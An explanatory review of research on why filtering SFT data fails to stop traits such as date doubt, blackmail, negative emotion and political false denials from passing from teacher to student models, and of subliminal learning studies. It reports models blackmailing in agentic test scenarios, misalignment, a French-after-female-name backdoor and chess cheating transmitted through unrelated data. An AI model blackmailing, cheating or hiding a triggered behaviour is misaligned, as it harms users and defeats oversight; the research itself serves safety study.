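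An obvious way to stop a bad behaviour is to delete the training answers that show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that such filters often work surprisingly poorly, and investigates why. The team studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT and that some other models lack:

- **Doubt about the date.** The model summarises documents dated 2026, and a grader checks whether its reasoning or answer questions that it really is 2026. The score is the percentage of rollouts with such doubt, over 800 prompts.
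- **Blackmail.** The model handles a company's email and comes across information that it could use to blackmail someone. This is a modified version of a well-known test called agentic misalignment, and the score is the percentage of rollouts with blackmail.
- **Negative emotion.** The user tells the model again and again that it is wrong, and a grader rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

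For comparison, the team needed a second model without these traits. They chose Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its SFT prompts and answers are public. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from that collection and made four training sets, which differed only in the answers. One set kept the original answers, written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For the other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 each answered every prompt once. The team then trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

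| Flash's training data | Doubt about the date | Blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own SFT data | Present | Present | Present |
| Olmo prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers | Present | Present | Lower |
| Olmo prompts, Kimi's or GLM's answers | Largely gone | Largely gone | Lower |
| Olmo prompts, original answers | Largely gone | Largely gone | Lower |

Whether a model doubted the date or resorted to blackmail depended on its teacher. The base model and prompts were the same in the last three rows, so only the answers can explain the difference. This partly answers the readers' question about pretraining, because Flash's pretraining did not produce these two traits when the SFT answers came from another source.

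A teacher that scored higher on a trait generally produced a student that scored higher, but the rates differed. Students doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often. A developer therefore cannot treat a large model's rate of bad behaviour as an upper limit for the small one.

By contrast, negative emotion fell when the team switched from Google's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Google's SFT data seems to encourage it, perhaps because the data includes answers that express frustration or lacks examples of how to respond to repeated criticism. Pretraining also seems to contribute, since Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Flash's after training on Olmo data.

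A model can avoid blackmail because it fails to notice the opportunity, which is probably why the finished Olmo model never does it. The team checked whether this also explained the low blackmail rate of Flash trained on the original Olmo answers. That version noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions of Flash, and when it did notice, it still blackmailed least often. Training on those answers therefore made Flash less inclined to blackmail, as well as slightly less likely to notice the opportunity.

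### Removing answers and replacing them

The team next looked for the answers that passed on the traits. They started with random mixtures, using Gemini's answer for some prompts and the original Olmo answer for the rest. Doubt about the date rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail followed a less regular pattern, and a smaller share seemed to be enough to produce it.

The team then grouped the prompts by content. A grading model marked 540 of the 10,000 prompts because Gemini's answer or the original one involved roleplay, and 734 because either answer mentioned a date. For most groups, the team trained Flash four times. The results below cover blackmail for the roleplay group and doubt about the date for the date group.

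| Marked prompts | All other prompts | Trait in Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Original Olmo answers | Appears |
| Removed | Original Olmo answers | Stays absent |
| Original Olmo answers | Gemini's answers | Disappears |
| Removed | Gemini's answers | Remains |

Gemini's answers to 5 to 7 percent of the prompts were enough to produce the trait. Replacing those answers prevented it, but removing the same prompts had almost no effect.

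The date prompts show how this can happen. If a developer removes all 734, Flash still trains on 9,266 answers from Gemini, none of which shows how to treat a date. When Flash later reads a document from 2026, it generalises from those answers and still doubts the date. The team describes related behaviour as leaking in to fill the gap. If the developer instead keeps the prompts and supplies answers from a model that accepts the date, Flash has direct examples of accepting it.

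This filter was broader than the one a developer would normally use. It removed every prompt where either answer mentioned a date, whether or not the answer expressed doubt. A few obvious examples left in the data are therefore unlikely to explain why the trait survived.

The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, so a student that learns to roleplay also learns to treat the test as a story with a blackmailer in it. By contrast, they think a student picks up doubt about the date most strongly from prompts about dates, though the doubt also fits the rest of Gemini's answers well enough to return without those prompts.

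Results from three other groups of prompts support this distinction. The groups were 210 prompts that Gemini or the original model refused, 2,327 where an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation, and 89 refusals from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts. Changing the answers in these groups affected doubt about the date no more than a random change of the same size would, but almost every change affected blackmail. Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, raised the blackmail rate even when all the other answers came from the Olmo set, and a filter aimed only at roleplay would miss them.

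The results also affect methods that try to trace a behaviour to individual training examples. These methods usually estimate what would change if a few examples were missing. If any large enough part of the data can produce a trait, removing a few examples changes nothing, so researchers using these methods find no cause. They can instead test a large part of the data at once by replacing its answers, which leaves the prompts and the size of the training set unchanged.

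Filters showed a similar weakness in tests on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 itself, where removing the 10 or 25 percent of SFT examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour usually worked no better than removing random examples. Refusal was the main exception. The same methods did much better on a simpler problem, where half of the training data was risky financial advice that made the model misaligned in other areas. A grading model picked out 97 percent of the harmful examples, and removing them cut the rate of misaligned answers from 19 percent to zero. Filtering seems to work when a trait comes from a distinct part of the data that a grader can recognise, but not when many ordinary examples each contribute a little.

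### Seven explanations for the failure of filters

Google DeepMind's team began with seven hypotheses about how a trait could survive a filter. Two of them involve a persona, the character that a model adopts as an assistant. These two are based on the persona selection model, the idea that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text and later training selects the one that best fits the examples.

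| Hypothesis | How the trait survives | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak forms of the trait, and the student extends them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers carry the trait between models with the same initialisation | Weakened |
| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it has read about Gemini | Simple versions weakened |
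| Persona from SFT | The remaining answers imply a character that would also have the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| Missing guidance | The prompts never cover the situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Weakened for date doubt and blackmail; possible for negative emotion |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Weakened for date doubt and blackmail |
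| Fixed by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Weakened for date doubt and blackmail |

The last three hypotheses predict that the choice of teacher makes little difference, so the experiment with four sets of answers is evidence against them for the two traits that followed the teacher. In the removal experiment, Flash had no date examples to follow, as the missing-guidance hypothesis assumes, but its behaviour still depended on the teacher. Flash doubted the date when the remaining answers came from Gemini and accepted it when they came from the Olmo set. It used habits from the rest of its SFT data, so pretraining alone did not decide the outcome.

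The main argument against subliminal learning is that Anthropic demonstrated it with students that started from the same initial model as their teacher, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initialisations. The team also notes that the students' rates did not match their teachers' in any simple way. The argument about initialisation would be weaker if Flash had learned from a larger Gemini model's probabilities during pretraining, which could have made the two models more alike.

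Flash probably did not learn a single "Gemini" persona that controls all three traits, because negative emotion did not appear and disappear with the other two. The smooth effect of the random mixtures mildly supports the idea that the student infers a persona from its SFT data, since each additional Gemini answer would make that persona slightly more likely. But mild examples of a trait would have a similar effect, and the team could not tell the two explanations apart.

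### Replications with openly available models

Few researchers can train a Gemini base model. In July 2026 Arthur Conmy, working independently, repeated parts of the study with open models from different developers. Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts from the Olmo collection, and a student made one training pass over the answers. Conmy used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Using a teacher and a student from different families largely rules out a shared initialisation as the cause.

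To study negative emotion, Conmy trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model on answers from Gemma 3 27B, which shows distress unusually often. A grading model first removed about 1,000 of the 20,000 examples because the prompt or answer scored 1 or more out of 10 for negative emotion. The student still showed more distress than one trained on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Its average score was only 0.68 out of 10, mostly from replies that scored 1 or 2, so it had inherited a much weaker form of the trait. A stricter filter that combined three grading passes removed nearly twice as many examples, but the average fell only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between runs.

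This differs from Google DeepMind's result, where negative emotion did not depend on the teacher. The prompts came from the same collection, so the difference probably comes from the models. Gemma 3 may pass on more distress than Gemini does, or Flash's base model may already have so much of the trait that a teacher adds little.

Conmy also tested whether the student showed distress because it identified as Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it showed just as much distress. Longer replies did not explain the result either, since students of Gemma also showed more distress per character of text.

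The effects were larger for the other two traits. The blackmail figures come from a version of the test in which the model's goal of serving American interests conflicts with the company's goal. For questions about China, the score is the share of documented facts the model denies, such as facts about Tiananmen or the Uyghurs.

| | Blackmail | False denials about China |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Qwen3.5 9B, about 44% |
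| Student | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Llama 3.2 3B, base model |
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| After training on the teacher's answers | 25.8% | over 30% |
| After removing related prompts | 26.2% | about 35% |
| With another model's answers on the subject | 8.7% | about 5% |

The blackmail result closely matches Google DeepMind's. Conmy found 844 prompts related to roleplay, about 4 percent of the total, but removing them did not change how often the student blackmailed. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from Qwen3.5 9B, which blackmails only 2 percent of the time, cut the increase in blackmail by about four-fifths. The student still blackmailed nearly twice as often as before training, which fits the earlier finding that blackmail can come from several parts of the data.

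For the questions about China, a grading model marked only 4 of the 20,000 examples as sensitive. A filter therefore had almost nothing to remove, and the false denials must have come from Qwen's answers on other subjects. Early follow-up experiments suggest that more general political content may be responsible. Conmy then wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student's rate of false denials fell to about 5 percent when the added answers were honest ones from Gemma 3 27B, but rose to 48 percent, slightly above the teacher's rate, when they were Qwen's own.

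These 660 examples made up about 3 percent of the final data, so a developer who knows about a fault can correct it with relatively few good answers on the right subject. The right subject can be hard to identify, though. The link between China prompts and false denials is obvious, but few people would have guessed that roleplay matters for blackmail, and Conmy doubts that researchers can always find such links automatically.

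### Traits that did not pass to the student

Not every student model picked up the blackmail. When Conmy trained the Qwen3.5 base model on Gemma 4's answers, it blackmailed in at most 1 percent of 90 attempts per condition. It engaged with the scenario but dismissed the compromising emails as personal. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model blackmailed once in 30 attempts, but it was too small to handle the scenario coherently, so its result is weak evidence. Nemotron, unlike the Qwen base model, had already been through post-training, but it is unclear whether this explains the different results.

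A company's test also found that a student model did not inherit its teacher's censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a model for financial reasoning on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the student acknowledged the evidence.

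CTGT's summary, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, describes a test using 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. One pair, for example, covered the famines of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores differed by 45 points between the China prompts and the others. Training changed each student's gap by no more than one point.

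Conmy's Llama and CTGT's GPT-OSS both trained on data with almost no content about China, yet only Llama acquired the false denials. Two differences could explain this. Llama trained on 20,000 general prompts, which give a student more evidence of how the teacher handles other subjects than CTGT's financial reasoning data does. Llama was also a base model that had not yet learned a way of answering political questions, while GPT-OSS is a finished OpenAI model with an established one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train both students on both kinds of data. Semafor notes that CTGT's study covered only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship didn't transfer.

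*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that one trait passed to the student and a related one did not. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several teachers, removed all names of models and companies, and trained open models on the rest. After training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model called itself Claude in 52.8 percent of its replies to questions about its identity. When trained instead on answers written by people, it did so in 2.8 percent.

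Writing style seems to be the main cause. When the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three models they tested. A model that has read a lot of Claude's text in pretraining can apparently recognise its style and infer Claude's name. Teachers whose style was probably less common in the pretraining data, such as GPT-5.5, had little effect.

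A large Qwen model that had learned to call itself Claude did not adopt Claude's views. After training on Claude's answers, it claimed to be Claude in 40.3 percent of replies, compared with 4.0 percent after training on human answers. It still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five attempts, while Claude called the island's status contested. Conversely, Conmy's student model kept Gemma's distress without believing that it was Gemma. A model's name for itself is therefore a poor guide to the traits it has inherited. The identity test used only 22 questions and one training run per setting.

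### From pairs of models to whole families

All these experiments used hard labels. Soft labels, like those used in the Gemma 2 family, might pass on more of a teacher's traits because they contain more information about the teacher. Conmy lists the effect of on-policy distillation as an open question.

The tests are also artificial. Google DeepMind calls the blackmail scenario "highly contrived", so a rate of 26 percent there does not mean the model would blackmail people in ordinary use. Comparing students of different teachers is more informative than the rates themselves, because every student faced the same scenario.

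Fine-tuning can cause some bad behaviour regardless of the teacher. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites evidence that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Google DeepMind's comparison largely avoids this problem because Flash had the same amount of training with every teacher. Conmy's blackmail experiment has a weaker control because its baseline of 4.7 percent comes from Nemotron before any further training. But replacing 4 percent of the answers removed most of the increase, so fine-tuning alone cannot account for the increase.

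Outside researchers have had trouble checking the results on dates. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test and found only slightly more doubt about the date in Gemma models' responses than in a Qwen model's. The reader also asked the team to publish its 800 prompts. Conmy gave 64 documents dated 2026 to each of eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models and found no doubt about the date in their responses. Three newer Gemini Flash models, including Gemini 3 Flash, showed none either. Since Google DeepMind had found the trait in a version of Gemini 3 Flash, Conmy's test may have been too weak to detect it.

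The largest gap is that none of these experiments followed a trait through several model sizes or compared distilling through a chain of models with distilling directly from one teacher. Google DeepMind trained one smaller sibling on one larger one's answers, and Conmy paired models from different families, with Nemotron larger than its teacher. Flash blackmailed more often than its teacher, so the rate of blackmail could rise at each step of a chain. It could also fall, as doubt about the date did from teacher to student.

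*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) traced a trait passed on by subliminal learning through ten generations of distillation. A measure of the trait inside the model dropped sharply at the first step and then declined slowly, and at the tenth generation it was still 57.5 percent of the teacher's value. The trait did not always appear in the model's behaviour, so an ordinary test could miss it. This is evidence that a trait can persist through many steps, but the experiment did not test the shrinking sizes, pruned weights and repeated post-training of a commercial family such as Ministral 3.

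## How can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

Changing a model, for example by giving it a new preference, slightly alters what it writes on every subject. A student model trained on that text can acquire the preference even if the text never mentions it. This is called subliminal learning, and it works best when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Researchers have proposed several explanations for it.

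### The owl experiment

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, leaving only lists such as "285, 574, 384". They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

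A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite. The control students also trained on numbers, so that training cannot explain the difference. The preference also passed through computer code.

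Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers also became misaligned, meaning here that they tended to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a teacher misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only correct solutions with harmless-looking reasoning, but the student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

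The trait may have passed through hints that the filters missed. The researchers looked for such hints by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and placing examples in a model's prompt. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also cites their finding that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect.

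Comparing different pairs of models gives stronger evidence. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A hint in the numbers that any model could pick up should have affected both. Preferences did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a small image classifier too. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, and nobody trains its extra outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It learns to recognise digits even though it never trains on a digit image or a digit output. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient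 Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students averaged 55 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent.

### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the subject of the data need not matter. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and training then moves the teacher by a small step $d$, to $\theta_0+d$. Let $f(x)$ be the starting model's outputs for an input $x$. Let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives, with one row per output and one column per weight, so that it gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

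$$f_T(x)\approx f(x)+Jd$$

The student still has the starting weights, so its outputs are $f(x)$. Suppose it trains to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of this loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is

$$J'\big(f(x)-f_T(x)\big)\approx -J'Jd$$

where $J'$ is the transpose of $J$, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Training moves the weights against the gradient. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the student's step is therefore

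$$s=\eta\,J'Jd$$

The inner product of this step with $d$ is positive if the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction:

$$d's=\eta\,d'J'Jd=\eta\,(Jd)'(Jd)=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so a small enough step cannot take the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. The argument holds for any input, including lists of numbers and images of noise. With soft labels, an extra weighting matrix appears between $J'$ and $J$, but the result still cannot be negative.

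The trait comes in through $d$. If the teacher took its step to reduce the loss on some task, such as answering "owl", then $d$ points in the direction that reduces that loss fastest. A student step whose inner product with $d$ is positive also reduces the loss, so the student gets slightly better at answering "owl".

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, and let $d=(0.3, 0.4)$. For one input, $J=(1, 2)$, so the teacher's output rises by 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights move by 0.1 · 1.1 · (1, 2) = (0.11, 0.22), and the inner product of this step with $d$ is 0.033 + 0.088 = 0.121. For another input, $J=(4,-3)$, so the teacher's output changes by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The student already matches the teacher on that input, so its weights do not change.

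The second input shows why the theorem gives a direction for the student's movement but not its size. If the teacher's change barely affects its outputs on the training data, $\|Jd\|^2$ is close to zero and the student hardly moves towards the teacher. Even a student that does move towards its teacher may not move far enough to change any of its answers.

In the digit classifier, the movement is small but consistent. Kitkana and Arora compared the gradients for matching the extra outputs and for recognising digits. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78 percent of steps. When they removed the shared component from every step where the cosine was positive, accuracy fell from 55 percent to 10 percent, the same as guessing. The student still matched the extra outputs as well as before, so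 this small overlap accounts for nearly all of the transfer.

The theorem covers only a single step from the shared starting point, so it does not guarantee that the overlap will last. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the same product, $J'J$, for the digit classifier and extend the analysis to many steps. They argue that part of the alignment persists, although the exact guarantee no longer holds because the weights drift and training on other examples interferes.

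The theorem also does not cover siblings of different shapes. The step $d$ has one entry for each of the teacher's weights, so a student with fewer weights cannot move along it, and the inner product is undefined. The proof also does not cover two models of the same shape with different initial weights, because their outputs differ for many reasons other than $d$, so $Jd$ no longer describes what the student has to learn. A pruned sibling keeps some of its parent's weights, but the proof does not cover it either, because pruning changes its outputs far more than a small training step would.

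The theorem fits distilling specialists into another copy of their common base model better, although the specialists' training still involves more than the one small step the theorem assumes. Transfer may also occur where the proof does not apply. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different initialisations and sizes.

### Do particular numbers carry the trait?

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, propose that some unrelated words and numbers are entangled, so raising a model's score for one also raises its score for the other. This happens because the model's final layer turns a few thousand internal values into scores for a much larger vocabulary, and so cannot adjust every token independently. In Qwen2.5 7B, "owl" is entangled with "087". A teacher that favours "owl" would therefore write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns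 to write "087" more often would also come to favour "owl".

The researchers tested this without any training by telling the model that it loved the number 23. The probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1 to 90 percent. Prompting with numbers worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on numbers worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared unusually often in the lists that the matching teacher wrote.

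In another test, the researchers stopped GPT-4.1 nano from generating any token with a probability below 5 percent. The transfer rate for owls fell from 60 percent to about 28 percent. Unlikely tokens therefore account for part of the effect, but much of it remained without them.

A later result counts against entanglement as the main cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after removing the entangled tokens from the training data. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. For example, if an owl-loving teacher would write 384 after "285, 574" and a cat-loving one would write 391, that position helps to distinguish the two teachers. About 5 percent of tokens are divergence tokens, according to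 *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026).

These two findings are compatible, because an entangled number can also be a divergence token. But divergence tokens only show where the signal is, not why learning to write 384 would make a model prefer owls. Entanglement could explain this, although *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that the word can refer to four things. The probabilities of two tokens may rise and fall together in a model's outputs, or the tokens may have similar vectors in its final layer. Researchers may also be able to read the animal from the model's internal state, or to change the animal by changing that state. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

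Results also differ on whether the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that kept only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. After this change, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in three small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent remained in four OLMo models with about a billion parameters. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled their lists, the frequencies of the numbers stayed the same but the effect was lost. Cloud and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions, while Tang and colleagues used base models, so the importance of order may vary between models.

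### A direction inside the model

The theorem compares two sets of weights, but the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its instructions. To explain this case, Blank and colleagues argue that an instruction to love owls has much the same effect as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that can shift a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to the model's internal list for each token. They argue that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generated.

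A vector can affect the scores of unrelated tokens. Suppose adding one raises the score of *owl* by 3 and the score of *384* by 0.2. Filtering removes every mention of owls but leaves slightly too many 384s. The student can match this excess by learning the vector, which also makes it favour owls.

Blank and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference in its internal values with and without the instruction. When they removed this vector but kept the instruction, students trained on the teacher's numbers picked up almost none of the trait. Students trained on the teacher's ordinary number lists developed a closely aligned vector of their own, and undoing that change removed more than half of the preference.

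The strength of the vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. For 4 of 16 animals, adding the vector to Qwen2.5 never made it name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The account also explains why transfer failed between different models, since each model represents concepts in its own way. OLMo 3 became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen2.5 had written when its own vector was added.

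Other experiments conflict with part of this account. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector if the teacher's bias came from one, but not if it came from a prompt. Blank and colleagues found the opposite for prompted teachers, and nobody has yet explained the difference. But both papers report that the signal depends on features specific to one model. In the first, adding the same kind of random noise to the teacher's and student's weights increased transfer by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama.

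### Spread to related traits

If a student learns a general direction rather than a single word, related preferences should change as well. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested this by measuring how training on one teacher's data changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. For a teacher with trait $z$ and an answer $z'$, the measure is

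$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z')=\text{average over questions of }\log\frac{\text{probability of }z'\text{ after training}}{\text{probability of }z'\text{ before training}}$$

An answer whose probability rises from 1 percent to 4 percent scores log 4, or about 1.39. In one case, a teacher that favoured emerald increased the student's score for green more than its score for emerald. In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and training conditions, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of those, an answer from the same group did, such as another shade of the same colour. A logarithmic measure can exaggerate small changes in rare answers, but the general pattern also appeared in the final probabilities.

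The same data can be used to compare two explanations, steering vectors and entangled tokens. Zhao and Zhong added each teacher's steering vector to the original model and checked which answers became more likely. Across twelve settings, the correlation between these changes and the actual transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for two measures based on entangled tokens. This favours the steering vector explanation, at least for simple preferences and for teachers and students that start from the same model.

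A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss a change in the student. The result also depends on how the test is worded. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

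Most of these experiments used preferences that a short prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex behaviours, with Qwen models of the same kind serving as teacher and student.

| What the teacher could do or tended to do | Student's training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the outputs of a small random network | Lists of words and general answers | 0.27 for the best linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
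| Count letters correctly | General answers | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answer in French after a female name | Lists of numbers | 0.0% after a male name | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheat at chess | Lists of numbers | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The scores in the first row show how much of the variation in the correct answers a model can predict. The small network turned four numbers into four others by an arbitrary rule, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn that rule. The student could not have known it from pretraining, so it learned a new skill from unrelated text.

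The trait in the third row is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, so it would be hard to find in an ordinary test. The student's training data contained neither names nor French.

A single steering vector does not fully reproduce these skills. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on the random-network task, and it scored 0.39, about the same as the student. But when they added 0.5 to each input number, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. For letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8 percent. These results are compatible with those of Blank and colleagues, who studied prompted preferences and did not claim that a vector explains everything. Vectors at several layers might reproduce more of a skill than the single-layer vectors tested.

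The soft labels that many developers use within model families made transfer much easier. On the random-network task, a student trained on the teacher's text alone scored 0.00, although it learned to answer in the right format. The backdoor transferred through 90,000 number lists with soft labels, but with hard labels it took 4.5 million lists to reach a peak of 17.0 percent.

Several choices also made transfer easier than it would be in commercial training. For the backdoor with soft labels, the researchers kept the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher. For the first three results in the table, they fine-tuned only the attention layers, which strengthened the effect. But commercial training uses far more data, and some of it may be related to the trait.

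### Does it depend on how the student is fine-tuned?

Many of these experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, split between a table with 8 columns and a table with 8 rows. It adds the product of these two tables to the original weights.

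In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on LoRA's restriction to low-rank updates. With 10,000 number lists, transfer in Qwen2.5 7B was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning.

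Feng and colleagues traced much of this pattern to two experimental choices. First, Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student.

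The second choice was the amount of data. With 500,000 different lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small set was much less effective. At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can memorise a small set of lists. As the number of different lists grows, memorising them takes an increasingly complicated change to the weights, and adopting the teacher's bias becomes the simpler way to predict them. Consistent with this, penalties that keep the weights close to their original values usually strengthened transfer, even though they might seem like a safeguard. The researchers picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case, so their figures show that transfer can happen but not how much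 is typical.

Other studies also found that transfer does not require LoRA. Tang and colleagues found it in a fully fine-tuned Pythia model with 160 million parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on 100,000 number lists multiplied the probability of the teacher's preferred answer by roughly 48 at rank 8 and 31 at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a teacher that preferred cats also generated cats more often than the original model did.

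A similar dispute concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Blank and colleagues found that transfer needed Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Three other groups (Nief et al., Feng et al. and Tang et al.) obtained transfer with plain gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for every weight. Feng and colleagues needed a much higher learning rate and 100,000 different lists, and the method failed when they instead repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of steps. The negative results therefore seem to apply only to particular settings.

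Nief and colleagues found that a student trained with Qwen's default instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when those instructions were present and in 12.9 percent without them. The original model's figure was 8.9 percent. Feng and colleagues used the default instructions in both training and testing, so it remains unclear whether more data would also make the preference appear in other contexts.

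### Do the hidden layers have to match?

Brockers and colleagues challenge the idea that the teacher and student must start from the same weights throughout the network. They returned to the digit classifier and gave the student new random weights in one part at a time.

A student with new hidden layers still learned to recognise digits if it had enough extra outputs to match. This also worked when the student had one more or one fewer layer than the teacher, or was a different kind of network. But new weights in the layer for the extra outputs nearly eliminated the effect, and new weights in the layer for the digits reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

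This happens because each extra output is a fixed mixture of the values in the last hidden layer. To match many such mixtures on many inputs, the student has to build an internal representation much like the teacher's. If the student's untrained digit layer resembles the teacher's, it can then use that representation. The student also needs a suitable capacity, because a student that was too narrow could not match the teacher, and one that was too wide fitted the noise images without learning the general pattern.

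This result is consistent with Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which shows that shared initial weights are enough for a small step in the right direction, but not that they are necessary. It is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' claim that shared initialisation is a strict prerequisite in the same kind of classifier. The disagreement may come from differences in which layers the researchers changed and how many extra outputs they used. Even with identical starting weights, the effect collapsed in very wide networks because training moved the output layers too far from their starting values.

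A language model's output layer is a table with a row for each token and a column for each hidden dimension. Siblings with different numbers of hidden dimensions, such as the Ministral models, cannot have identical tables. Brockers and colleagues cite evidence that models in one family still arrange their tokens in similar ways relative to each other. They predict that a shared teacher could therefore pass traits to students of various sizes, but they have tested only image classifiers.

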